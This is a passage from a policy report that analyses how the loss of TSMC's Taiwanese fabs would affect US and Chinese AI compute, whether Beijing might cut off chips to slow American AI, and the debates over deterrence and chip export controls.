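| TSMC and Amkor packaging plants in Arizona | 2028–2029 |
| Existing designs moved to Samsung or Intel | 2–3 years |
| TSMC's 3-nanometre fab in Japan | From 2028, if the war doesn't disrupt it |
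| New fabs begun after the loss | 4–6 years |

The last estimate is longer than Wei's two to three years for building a fab because construction is only part of the work. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and reached volume production more than four years later. A government in an emergency could speed up permits and pay for round-the-clock construction, but it would have more trouble getting machines. ASML sells roughly 50 EUV scanners a year, so replacing even the hundred that TSMC had in 2022 would take its entire output for two years.

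TSMC would also struggle to pay for its American plants. Its investment in Arizona is due to reach $265 billion, and it expects to spend $60–64 billion on expansion worldwide in 2026. Most of the money comes from what its Taiwanese fabs earn, so if they were gone, governments or customers would have to finance the American plants.

### Existing chips keep working

If TSMC's fabs were destroyed, AI developers would lose most of their supply of new chips, but the GPUs already installed in American data centers would keep working. At first, an American AI company could train the same models and serve the same users as before.

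The loss grows with time because developers' stock of compute had been growing fast. If a developer's compute would have doubled every year, two years without new chips would leave it with a quarter of what it would have had. More generally, if compute would have grown by a factor of g each year, a halt of T years leaves the developer with 1/g^T of its planned total.

| Planned growth | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
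|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| Doubling every year | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| Tripling every year | 33% | 11% | 4% |

The amount of new AI compute could plausibly double every year. In January 2026 TSMC expected its AI revenue to grow at an annual rate in the mid to high 50s per cent over five years, and by July its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said growth would be stronger than that. If spending on AI chips grew 55% a year and each dollar bought 30% more compute than the year before, the compute added each year would be roughly double the previous year's.

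Under those conditions, one year's deliveries equal everything the developer had at the start of the year. Losing them would do more harm to a company that planned to train a much larger model the next year than to one that mainly wanted to keep its current service running. When deliveries resumed at the old pace, the developer would still be two years behind its original plan.

### How long would it take China to catch up?

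Suppose the West (the United States and its allies) has 10 units of compute and China has 1. These numbers are invented. In peacetime both double every year, so the West keeps ten times as much compute as China. Suppose instead that TSMC's fabs stop, the West adds nothing and China keeps doubling. After t years China has 2^t units, so it catches up when 2^t = 10, which takes about 3.3 years.

If the West can still add 2 units a year, China catches up when 2^t = 10 + 2t, which takes about 4.2 years and leaves both sides with about 18.4 units. Those 2 units are only a fifth of the 10 that the West would have added in the first year, but they delay China by almost a year. If the West adds nothing, each doubling of its initial lead also delays China by a year, so China would take 4.3 years to close a 20-to-1 gap.

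The weak point is the assumption that China's compute keeps doubling. Fighting, sanctions or shortages could slow its production, with very different results.

| What happens to China's compute | Years to draw level if the West adds nothing | Years if the West adds 2 units a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Stops growing for one year, then doubles every year | 4.3 | 5.4 |
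| Grows 40% a year | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| Grows by 1 unit a year | 9 | Never |
| Grows by 1 unit in the first year, then stops | Never | Never |

The last row is a real possibility, because without foreign photoresist China's advanced production would probably stop within a year. The row above it resembles Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei's yearly output would hardly grow between 2026 and 2028 if it could use only Chinese memory. Epoch AI's much more optimistic forecast for 2030 implies that Huawei's output would roughly double each year. Both forecasts are for peacetime.

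China's low starting output makes catching up even harder. At its 2026 production rate, China would need about 21 years to make as much compute as Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026.

The West would also recover eventually. Suppose it adds 2 units a year for three years, reaching 16, while an undisturbed China reaches 8. If both double from then on, China stays at half the Western total. China would catch up only if the outage lasted longer than the time it needs to close the gap. If the fabs were destroyed, recovery would take perhaps four to six years, and China could catch up if the war barely affected its own production. That is unlikely if sanctions or fighting interrupt Chinese production for more than a year.

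Still, the West's lead could shrink a great deal before China caught up. If China doubled each year for two years while the West added nothing, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 2.5:1. China would have 4 units, the same as in peacetime, so the whole change would come from the West having 10 units instead of 40.

### What would soften the loss?

Inventories would help only briefly. The shortage has left few chips unused, and TSMC checks data centres' progress to make sure its customers aren't storing chips they can't install. TSMC held about 82 days of inventory in the third quarter of 2026, but much of that was probably in Taiwan, and some was unfinished. In the example, two extra months of normal deliveries would give the West about 1.7 units on top of its 10.

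Companies could also use their chips for longer. Accelerators lose value quickly as more efficient generations replace them, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). Much of that loss is due to newer chips being better, because an old GPU can still do the same arithmetic as when it was new. If a company that normally retires a fifth of its chips each year kept them instead, it would still have nearly all of its original stock after two years, rather than 64%. It would pay more for electricity than with newer chips and have trouble replacing old chips that failed.

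Better algorithms would matter more. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given result every year, a developer with no new chips could get four times as much out of its old ones after two years. These gains would do less for the West's lead over China, because many algorithmic improvements spread through publications, openly released models and staff who change jobs. Algorithmic progress might also slow, since researchers need compute to test their ideas.

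The quickest remedy would be to reallocate existing chips. For example, a developer that uses 30% of its compute for training and research and 70% for serving customers could move 15 percentage points from customers to training. This would raise its training and research compute by half, but customers would face higher prices or slower service. Governments could also direct TSMC's Arizona plant, Samsung and Intel to use wafers for AI chips instead of phone and PC chips. This would work best where an AI chip was already in production, as Nvidia's is in Arizona.

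### What would make it worse?

The remaining fabs need many of the same suppliers. Fabs in Arizona would still depend on photoresist from Japan and HBM mostly from South Korea. If fighting closed ports in both countries, as in Bloomberg's war scenario, American fabs could be undamaged but unable to produce finished accelerators.

TSMC's Arizona factories also rely on its researchers in Taiwan. The company starts each new process in Taiwan because its production and research and development teams have to work closely together. American engineers could keep running the 4-nanometre line, but they would find it much harder to start production at 2 nanometres without colleagues who had already done it.

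AI servers need central processors (CPUs) as well as accelerators. Wei said in July that almost all the companies designing data-centre CPUs were TSMC customers. Intel makes many of its own CPUs, so some supply would continue. The chips in network switches, which let thousands of GPUs work on one model, may be harder to replace because TSMC makes most of the leading ones.

A shortage of cheap chips could also delay servers that use expensive ones. Every server needs power-management chips, which regulate the voltage that reaches each component. Manufacturers make them on processes as old as 90 or 180 nanometres, and Wei said AI data centres had already caused a shortage. The shortage would get worse if China stopped exporting its older chips, as Bloomberg's scenario assumes. American companies could redesign circuit boards around other parts much faster than they could replace a GPU, but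 each redesign would take months of engineering and testing.

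## Would Beijing cut off Taiwan's chips in order to slow American AI?

Beijing probably would not cut off Taiwan's chips solely to slow American AI. Doing so would make sense only if China's leaders thought that advanced AI would decide the rivalry, that China was losing, and that a shortage of new chips would stop the United States in time. Chinese policy shows few signs of those beliefs. Chinese AI models trail American ones by months, and American data centres would keep running without new deliveries. But China's leaders could change their minds about AI before companies could move their factories out of Taiwan. In a political crisis over Taiwan, the prospect of slowing American AI could be an extra reason to act.

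### The case for a cut-off

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick made the fullest version of this argument in August 2025. American companies lead narrowly in AI, and much of that lead depends on Taiwanese chips that China can't freely buy. Many American policymakers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks, within a few years. Some say openly that the United States can't let China get it first. If Chinese leaders came to fear the United States getting it first, they might see moving against Taiwan as a way to achieve unification and also end America's advantage in chips.

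Stopping TSMC's Taiwanese factories would hurt the United States most while nearly all its AI chips pass through them. Each fab and packaging plant that opens in Arizona makes American companies less dependent on them, so a government that wanted to slow American AI would have reason to act early. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point out that several political deadlines and events fall in the same period. Xi Jinping has ordered China's armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, the Communist Party holds its next congress late that year, and Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028.

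Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Ben Thompson replied in Stratechery that if the United States gained a decisive lead in military AI, China's best strategy would be to remove TSMC. He pointed out that the United States once had a nuclear monopoly, but that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends on factories in Taiwan that China could destroy without invading.

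### What would Beijing have to believe?

In the payoff model, rR is the value Beijing places on its rival's loss. For a government that fears American AI, that value depends on how much a cut-off would reduce the danger and how bad the danger is. Define:

- p₀: the probability, in Beijing's view, that the United States gains a decisive AI advantage if China leaves the fabs alone
- p₁: the same probability if China cuts off the chips
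- D: the harm to China if the United States gains that advantage
- K: the net cost of a cut-off to China, meaning the losses from war, sanctions and missing chips, minus any political gain

A cut-off is worthwhile to Beijing only if

(p₀ − p₁)D > K

Suppose, using invented numbers, that K is 300 and D is 1,000. The cut-off must then lower the probability by more than 30 percentage points. Leaders who put that probability at 20% would have no reason to act, even if a cut-off were certain to reduce it to zero. But if they thought an American victory in AI would end Communist Party rule, and put D at 10,000, a reduction of just over 3 points would be enough. Their decision can therefore depend more on their beliefs about AI than on anything about chips.

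Beijing would need to hold five beliefs:

- Advanced AI will be decisive, so D is very large.
- China is losing, so p₀ is high.
- New chips are what keep the United States ahead.
- A cut-off would delay American AI for long enough to matter, so p₁ is well below p₀.
- China could bear the response, so K is not too large.

### Does Beijing expect AI to be decisive?

China's government clearly thinks AI is important. Pham and Scholten describe self-sufficiency in AI and advanced chips as a central part of its 15th Five-Year Plan, which frames the goal as strategic independence. Defense One (2025) reported that Chinese state media were increasingly promoting the idea that AGI would arrive by 2029. That is weak evidence of what Xi expects, since state media can publish forecasts that the government doesn't act on.

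There is less evidence that Beijing expects a sudden, decisive breakthrough. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call it debatable whether Xi thinks AGI is near. They think China is concentrating on practical uses such as robotics, while hedging with "brain-inspired" and other alternatives to large language models. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, found that most reports on Chinese official thinking agreed. Chinese experts expected a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy would matter as much as having the best model, and did not think a profound strategic disadvantage was imminent.

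Beijing has also chosen to leave about 600,000 Nvidia H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which suggests it does not think the next two years of AI will decide its fate. If it did, it would surely let the chips in before considering a war.

China's nuclear weapons give it another reason to worry less about American AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI won't end mutual nuclear vulnerability. No country could test a disarming first strike in advance, and the defender could hide its weapons, use decoys or find other ways to deliver them. So even if AGI gave a country an enormous economic and military lead, it couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

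Hendrycks and colleagues are less sure. They suggest that AI might find nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence work. They also describe a lesser advantage, "subnuclear dominance", which would leave nuclear deterrence in place but let one country overpower its rivals in conflicts below the nuclear level. This matters more for Taiwan, because nuclear weapons would protect the Chinese mainland but might not help China take an island that the United States could defend easily with AI-enabled conventional forces. Chinese leaders could therefore doubt that American AI threatened their survival and still fear that it would permanently prevent them from taking Taiwan.

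### Is China losing, and are chips the reason?

Chinese AI models are generally thought to be only months behind American ones, though the true gap is hard to judge, Sherry Hsiao writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026). The gap had appeared to narrow since May, and in July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI alarmed Washington and Wall Street with its Kimi K3 model.

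The difference in computing power is much larger. Pham and Scholten give the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China about 15%, though they note that the US Federal Reserve considers the data uncertain. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick cite the heads of Huawei's cloud business and of DeepSeek on Chinese companies' lack of computing power, and report that the shortage forced DeepSeek to delay a model.

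If Chinese companies can stay within months of the leaders on a fifth of the compute, Beijing might gain very little by taking chips away from the Americans. But those companies might be keeping up only because they can copy. American developers accuse Chinese rivals of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. If distillation accounts for much of China's progress, slowing American AI would also slow the Chinese companies that learn from it.

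A lead of several months would look more threatening if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine this fitting ten years of progress into one. At that speed, a country that started six months before its rival would make five years of progress, at today's pace, before the rival began. Chinese leaders who expected this could feel they were losing even if published models looked nearly equal.

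### Would a cut-off work in time?

Because existing chips would keep running, a cut-off is a poor answer to a breakthrough that is already close.

The earlier example shows how poor a tool a cut-off would be for slowing American AI. The West starts with 10 units of compute. In peacetime this doubles every year, but after a cut-off the West can add only 2 units a year. Suppose a breakthrough would need a certain amount of compute with today's methods, and that better algorithms halve this amount every year.

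| Units needed with today's methods | Arrival in peacetime | Arrival after a cut-off | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 months | 9–10 months | 3–4 months |
| 40 | 1 year | 19 months | 7 months |
| 160 | 2 years | 39 months | 15 months |
| 640 | 3 years | 5 years | 2 years |

To delay an American AI breakthrough by two years, Beijing would have to cut off Taiwan's chips three years before the breakthrough was due. At that point its leaders would be least certain that it was coming, or that the Americans would get there first. If they waited for good evidence, a cut-off would delay the breakthrough by only a few months.

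The delays would be longer if a shortage of compute also slowed research into algorithms, which is quite likely. In the extreme case where algorithms didn't improve at all, the 20-unit breakthrough would take one year in peacetime and five years after a cut-off. To benefit from the delay, Beijing would also need to keep China's own AI advancing through a war that could stop its advanced chip production within a year.

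### Could Beijing bear the response?

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 11* (2025) reports that new equipment and constant military activity near Taiwan have made China better able to begin a blockade or invasion with little warning.

Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war with the United States would reduce China's GDP by 11% in the first year. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick list reasons why Xi may not want to take such a risk soon: youth unemployment is high, the property market is in trouble, investors are nervous, and the armed forces have had corruption scandals and have little combat experience.

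The worst outcome depends on whether the United States would fight. Some Americans argue that it shouldn't. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) argues that guarding TSMC's factories could not justify American intervention against a nuclear-armed China. If Beijing expected that view to prevail, K would be much smaller.

But an attack meant to slow American AI would be more likely than most to provoke the United States. It would succeed only by seriously harming America's largest companies and, if Beijing's fears were right, its future military power. A president who thought AI decisive would have strong reason to treat that as an attack on the country and to make sure China gained nothing from the delay. If Beijing believes AI is important enough to justify a war, it can't easily assume that Washington wouldn't respond.

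The rough estimates below combine these judgements. Each is the chance that China's leaders will firmly hold a belief by 2030, assuming they hold the ones above it.

| Belief | Rough chance |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI will be decisive | 20–40% |
| China is losing | 30–50% |
| New chips keep the United States ahead | 60–80% |
| A cut-off would work in time | 20–40% |
| China could bear the response | 10–25% |

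Multiplying these gives a chance of about 0.1–2% that slowing American AI would by itself seem a sufficient reason to attack. Nobody can measure such beliefs from outside, and a single event, such as a startling American military demonstration, could change several of them at once. Still, other research also suggests that the chance is low. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged that AGI was unlikely to cause a preventive war, a war started to stop a rival from growing stronger. They thought a country was more likely to start such a war to keep its own AGI monopoly than to prevent another country's. A Chinese attack on American chip supplies would have the second, less likely motive.

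Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The parallel is partial, but it shows that a government can take a rival's future weapon very seriously and still decide that stopping it isn't worth a war.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded from a later RAND version of the Burdette and Demelash paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, that AI makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI (Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*). Leaders need to learn about the technology in order to govern it, but teaching them could therefore also make them more afraid of losing.

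### Does progress at SMIC and Huawei make a cut-off more tempting?

Self-sufficiency both strengthens and weakens Beijing's motive to cut off Taiwan's chips to slow American AI. The more chips China makes itself, the less it loses from stopping TSMC and the better it can use the American delay. But it also has less need to stop TSMC, because it is catching up anyway.

Another invented example, with D at 1,000, shows how these effects can combine.

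| China's position | p₀ | p₁ | Benefit of a cut-off, (p₀ − p₁)D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind, with few chips | 60% | 50% | 100 |
| Catching up, with a growing supply | 40% | 15% | 250 |
| Nearly level | 10% | 5% | 50 |

China would be most tempted to cut off Taiwan's chips when it is moderately behind the West. When it is far behind, it has the most to fear, but the West would recover before China overtook it. When it is nearly level, it can overtake quickly but has little reason to fight. If the net cost of a cut-off were 200, only the China in the middle row would have a reason to act.

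China is probably still between the first two rows. Its models are close to the best, but its companies add only about a twentieth as much compute each year as Nvidia does. In Epoch AI's optimistic forecast for Chinese memory, Huawei's output rises up to twentyfold between 2026 and 2030, which would move China clearly into the middle. But by then packaging plants in Arizona should be open, so a cut-off would hurt the United States less. China may therefore become able to exploit a cut-off only as the opportunity that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe is shrinking. The risk would be greatest if Chinese production grew quickly and the American plants were late.

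China is also separating its AI industry from Taiwan by choice. Hsiao reports that Chinese regulators were considering whether to ban companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using overseas chipmakers, including TSMC, for their advanced chips. She takes this as evidence that Beijing doesn't want Taiwan for its chip factories. That seems right if it means Beijing doesn't want to seize the fabs, but Beijing could still want to stop them, because a government that might one day cut off TSMC's output would also want its own companies to do without it first.

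### What happened in simulation games?

Role-playing games are one of the few ways to watch people make this decision. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to build advanced AI. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and decides how to use its research effort. The facilitator then decides the results using dice rolls and scores for each team's military, diplomatic and cyber strength.

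*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games that Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The players came from AI companies, think tanks, universities, insurers and other groups. At least 39 games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance. About half took place in Britain and seven in the United States. Most of the rest were online or elsewhere in Europe, and none took place in China.

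In around a third of the most recent games, compute was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and the Chinese team invaded and took over TSMC's factories. This set American and other Western AI companies back significantly. In some games China also gained, because it got the factories running again. The players were therefore often trying both to gain the factories for China and to slow American AI, so the one-third figure doesn't measure the second motive alone.

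Taiwan often came up in the games but rarely determined the outcome. Losing the fabs slowed AI development but didn't stop it, and made the world less stable. More often, the government and company that were behind in the race attacked near the end to stop the leader from finishing. They often used cyber operations, which players seemed to regard as a smaller breach of international norms than military force.

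These games show which ideas occur to well-informed people under pressure. Many players evidently saw the link between compute and Taiwan without anyone telling them to act on it. The games can also reveal consequences that a planner might miss, such as the distrust that follows a supply disruption.

But a third of the games doesn't mean a one-third chance of war. The rules assumed that AI would be as transformative as farming or the steam engine, so the players had good reason to hold the first of the five beliefs. Players who invaded Taiwan faced no real personal, financial or political losses. Most players were Westerners, and the facilitators noticed that many felt less comfortable in Chinese roles. Captured fabs could also restart more easily in the game than they probably would in reality.

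The evidence is also less exact than it sounds. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and they don't say how many games they counted as "most recent". If there were 15, a third would be five games, and the true rate among similar players could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

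### Are there cheaper ways to slow a rival?

Beijing has several other options, and most of them carry less risk.

| Option | Effect on American AI | Main drawback for Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting rare-earth exports | Raises costs and delays some hardware | Buyers find other suppliers |
| Copying and espionage | Little, but helps China keep up | Leaves the United States in front |
| Cyber operations against AI projects | Could delay particular projects | Uncertain results; invites the same in return |
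| Blockade of Taiwan | Stops most new chips while it lasts | Large economic losses and a risk of war |
| Destroying the fabs | Severe for several years | Probable war, with no way to undo the damage |

China has already used the first option. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare-earth metals and magnets, which manufacturers need for many electronic products, and extended the rules to some activity outside China. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick take this as a sign that Beijing is more willing to escalate, but they also expect its economic leverage to weaken over time. Export controls are especially useful to Beijing because it can lift them in exchange for concessions, such as looser American controls on chips.

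Cyber operations are cheaper than a blockade and easier to deny, and Beijing could aim them at the particular AI project that worried it. Destroying TSMC's fabs would disrupt production of Apple's phones and Toyota's cars as well as American AI, and most of the world would blame China. If Beijing cared mainly about AI, it would therefore have strong reasons to try everything else first.

If Beijing acted on the spoiler motive, it would most plausibly do so through a blockade, which could interrupt chip exports without destroying the fabs and could be lifted after a concession. But Bloomberg estimates that a full year of blockade would cut China's GDP by 8.9%. Pham and Scholten add that even non-military pressure, if it paralysed Taiwan, would give foreign suppliers a reason to hold back China's chip industry, because trouble in Taiwan would quickly spread to those suppliers.

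If Beijing blockaded Taiwan, it would most likely do so for political reasons, but the harm to American AI could influence how long the blockade lasted. The United States would lose more of its planned growth in compute each month, so Beijing would have a reason to wait, and Washington would have a reason to settle or to break the blockade quickly.

### Could threats of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks and colleagues think that threats against AI projects could prevent a war over AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared attack because the other could always strike back. Under MAIM, countries don't try to build an AI capable of dominating everyone else because they expect their rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spying, go on to secret interference and open cyberattacks,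 and in the worst case attack data centres or threaten other targets.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe this is already the default situation, because AI projects are easy to disrupt and hard to protect. Rivals would have reason to disrupt a project because it might succeed and give its owner control over them, or fail and release an AI that nobody controls. To keep the arrangement stable, the paper recommends that governments make clear what they would do at each stage, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary AI services.

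Hendrycks and colleagues mention tampering with chip factories as a form of covert sabotage, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists destroying chip supply chains among the most extreme steps in this scheme. The paper adds that stability would require each side to see what the other is doing and be able to sabotage it.

Threatening TSMC's fabs would be a bad way to deter American AI projects. A threat works best if the rival can avoid the punishment by complying. Beijing could stop a cyber campaign once an American company ended the targeted project, but it couldn't bring back a destroyed fab. The damage would also come too slowly to stop a project that already had its chips.

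MAIM has drawn wider criticism, first in Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and then in Mazarr's own essay. His main objections are:

- Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible.
- No clear threshold separates acceptable progress from dangerous progress, and intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war.
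- A country that reached superintelligence first could block the attack that was supposed to stop it.
- Each side would watch the other with growing paranoia, and a mistake could start a war.

Mazarr also makes the strong objection that the Cold War comparison is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that better hardware and algorithms would probably make any balance of deterrence temporary.

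Mazarr's first objection is weaker when applied to Taiwan, but the others are more worrying. Chip production is much more concentrated than data centres and lies outside the United States, so a Chinese threat to the fabs is more credible than one against hundreds of American sites. But Beijing would have to decide years in advance, on poor information, that an American project would become dangerous.

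Some of the critics would rather make an attack pointless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the danger comes from the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the AI industry resilient enough to survive disruption. Mazarr would add promises by both governments not to attack each other's AI. Promises between rivals are hard to trust, but the two countries have a starting point. In May 2026 they agreed that AI safety measures are important, and Hsiao reported in September that official talks on AI were expected to follow.

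### How much would AI add to the politics of Taiwan?

Beijing wanted Taiwan long before anyone made advanced chips there. The Council on Foreign Relations makes this point against the idea that China wants the fabs, and it applies equally to the idea that China wants to destroy them. AI was on the agenda when Xi met Donald Trump in May 2026, but Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between their countries and warned of conflict if Washington mishandled it. Hsiao argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance much more for Washington than for Beijing, where Xi has tied his legacy to unification.

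Those political aims mostly give Beijing reasons not to attack the fabs just to slow American AI. Wrecking the fabs without taking the island would bring Beijing no closer to ruling it. The attack would impoverish people Beijing claims as its citizens and probably end any chance that they would accept unification peacefully. According to the German Marshall Fund, Beijing still prefers to coerce Taiwan into unification without open war, and major military action would be a high-stakes gamble.

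If Beijing were already close to choosing war for political reasons, such as a Taiwanese move towards formal independence, the prospect of slowing American AI could tip the decision. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to remain the main influence on Beijing, with AI as an added incentive.

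## Should China be kept dependent on Taiwanese chips?

China should probably be kept dependent on Taiwan for phone processors and other ordinary chips, because they give it a lot to lose in a war and add little to its AI. The case for supplying advanced AI processors is weaker, because they would strengthen Chinese AI immediately and Beijing now limits how many its companies can import. Moving production out of Taiwan would leave China less to gain from disrupting American AI, but it might also make the United States less willing to defend the island.

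### Thompson's plan

In February 2025, Ben Thompson proposed a plan in Stratechery to make China dependent on Taiwan again. The United States would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and have their own designs made at TSMC, but it would close the loopholes in its ban on selling them chipmaking tools.

He expected Huawei to choose TSMC over SMIC if it could, whatever the company told Xi Jinping about not needing foreign chipmakers. Huawei's use of a shell company to get TSMC's dies supports this. If Huawei could use TSMC, he argued, SMIC would get fewer orders and Huawei would feel less urgency about improving it. His case for selling Nvidia chips was partly that Chinese developers who can buy them have little reason to build an alternative to Nvidia's CUDA programming tools, which they would otherwise need.

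Thompson admitted that he found some of these ideas distasteful or even dangerous. Selling the chips would remove the main constraint on Chinese AI, though he thought DeepSeek's success had already cast doubt on how well it worked. A stricter tool ban might lead China to develop its own machines, leaving Western toolmakers with new competitors and less money for research.

The payoff model shows why he wants both halves of the plan. Excluding any gain from hurting a rival, the chip part of Beijing's payoff is N(q − a), where N is the value of the chips China needs and can't make, a is the share it can buy from Taiwan, and q is its chance of capturing working fabs. The example below uses invented numbers for AI processors only, with q at 5%.

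| Policy | N | a | Chip payoff, without the rival's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few chip sales, some tool sales | 60 | 0.1 | −3 |
| Few chip sales, no tool sales | 80 | 0.1 | −4 |
| Free chip sales, some tool sales | 60 | 0.8 | −45 |
| Free chip sales, no tool sales (Thompson) | 80 | 0.8 | −60 |
| No chip or tool sales | 80 | 0 | +4 |

Banning tools adds 15 points of restraint if China can buy chips freely, but only 1 point if it can buy few.

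### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei would ban sales of chips and chipmaking tools to China. At Davos in January 2026, he responded to the American decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China by comparing selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) also quotes him as warning of "incredible national security implications".

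In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that chips and chipmaking tools are the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. He thinks China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for developing such AI will probably fall within those years. Selling China chips now would therefore help it when it mattered most. He fears that the Communist Party would use powerful AI for surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons, and that whichever country leads in AI could keep extending its advantage, because each generation of AI can help design the next.

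Amodei has a commercial interest in this, because Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies. But Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026), so criticising Nvidia's sales also carries some risk for him.

The size of the effect depends on how many chips China gets. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Chinese companies could then build training systems as powerful as the best American ones at about 50% higher cost. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly argues that a few hundred thousand H200s would matter much less than several million, because companies need many chips for research and serving customers as well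 as for training.

Those sales would also take chips from American buyers. The H200 uses TSMC's 4-nanometre process and much of the same memory and packaging capacity as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and all of these are scarce.

China would get these benefits before the United States got much deterrence in return. Suppose China makes 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year and buys 2 million H200s a year. After two years it has added 6.2 million H100-equivalents, compared with 2.2 million without the sales. If TSMC's factories then stop, China loses the 2 million chips a year it would have bought but keeps those it already has.

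The deterrent is also small in economic terms. At $30,000 each, 2 million H200s would cost $60 billion a year, or 0.3% of China's GDP. A shortage of ordinary chips would cost China perhaps 3–6% of GDP in the first year. If Beijing valued AI far above its price, losing the H200s would deter it much more, but buying them would also benefit it much more. It is therefore hard to find a level of sales that would deter Beijing much while helping Chinese AI only a little.

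Thompson's best reply is his warning that a decisive American lead could itself provoke an attack. Amodei would rather rely on military strength, and he thinks AI-controlled drones would probably be key to defending Taiwan. But Thompson worries about the years before the United States has that strength. If, as estimated above, there is only a 0.1–2% chance that by 2030 China would see slowing American AI as reason enough on its own to attack, selling China millions of chips to reduce that chance looks like a poor trade. The case for selling would be much stronger if the chance were 10 or 20%.

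### Huang's case for selling

Jensen Huang's argument for selling chips to China concerns American industry more than Taiwan. He told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by ABC News, that the United States should protect its security first but should also "go and compete" and export as much technology as it can. He said Chinese chip companies had become "giants" while the controls kept Nvidia out. As Nvidia's chief executive, Huang had an obvious interest in these sales. He left that post on November 12, 2026, according to an Nvidia announcement that day.

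His account of the market is broadly right. The broker Bernstein estimated that Nvidia had about 40% of it in 2025 and Huawei roughly the same, according to ABC News. Huawei therefore has more customers than before to pay for its research and find faults in its software. But selling China more Nvidia chips might not reverse this. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, notes that Huawei is investing in technology that lets CUDA programs run on other companies' chips. If that works, Chinese developers could use Nvidia's chips for as long as they were available and switch later with little difficulty.

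A compromise would be to sell China only chips no better than those it already makes. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes this, counting only Chinese chips available in commercially relevant quantities, so that a single prototype wouldn't raise the limit. The proposal would also restrict the number sold. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers the benefit of each new American design. This would limit the harm but create little dependence, because if the supply stopped, buyers could replace much of what they lost with Chinese chips.

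Just Security prefers renting China computing power to selling it chips. If China rented 4 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres instead of buying them, Washington could order the operators to cut off China's access in a war. Unlike under Thompson's plan, China would then lose the use of existing machines as well as future deliveries, but it would keep any models it had already trained. The rule Washington introduced in November 2026 restricts such rentals, though a generous licensing policy could still allow them.

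### Why control tools more tightly than chips?

Thompson and Amodei disagree about selling chips to China, but both would ban the sale of chipmaking tools. Unlike a single chip, a production line keeps adding to China's compute for years. Suppose imported machines let SMIC process another 1,000 wafers a month. At a 23% yield, each wafer would supply enough good dies for about 16 Ascend 950s, or 8 H100-equivalents. Over five years the line would provide about 480,000 H100-equivalents, if Huawei could get the memory. It would also give SMIC's engineers experience they could use on the next line.

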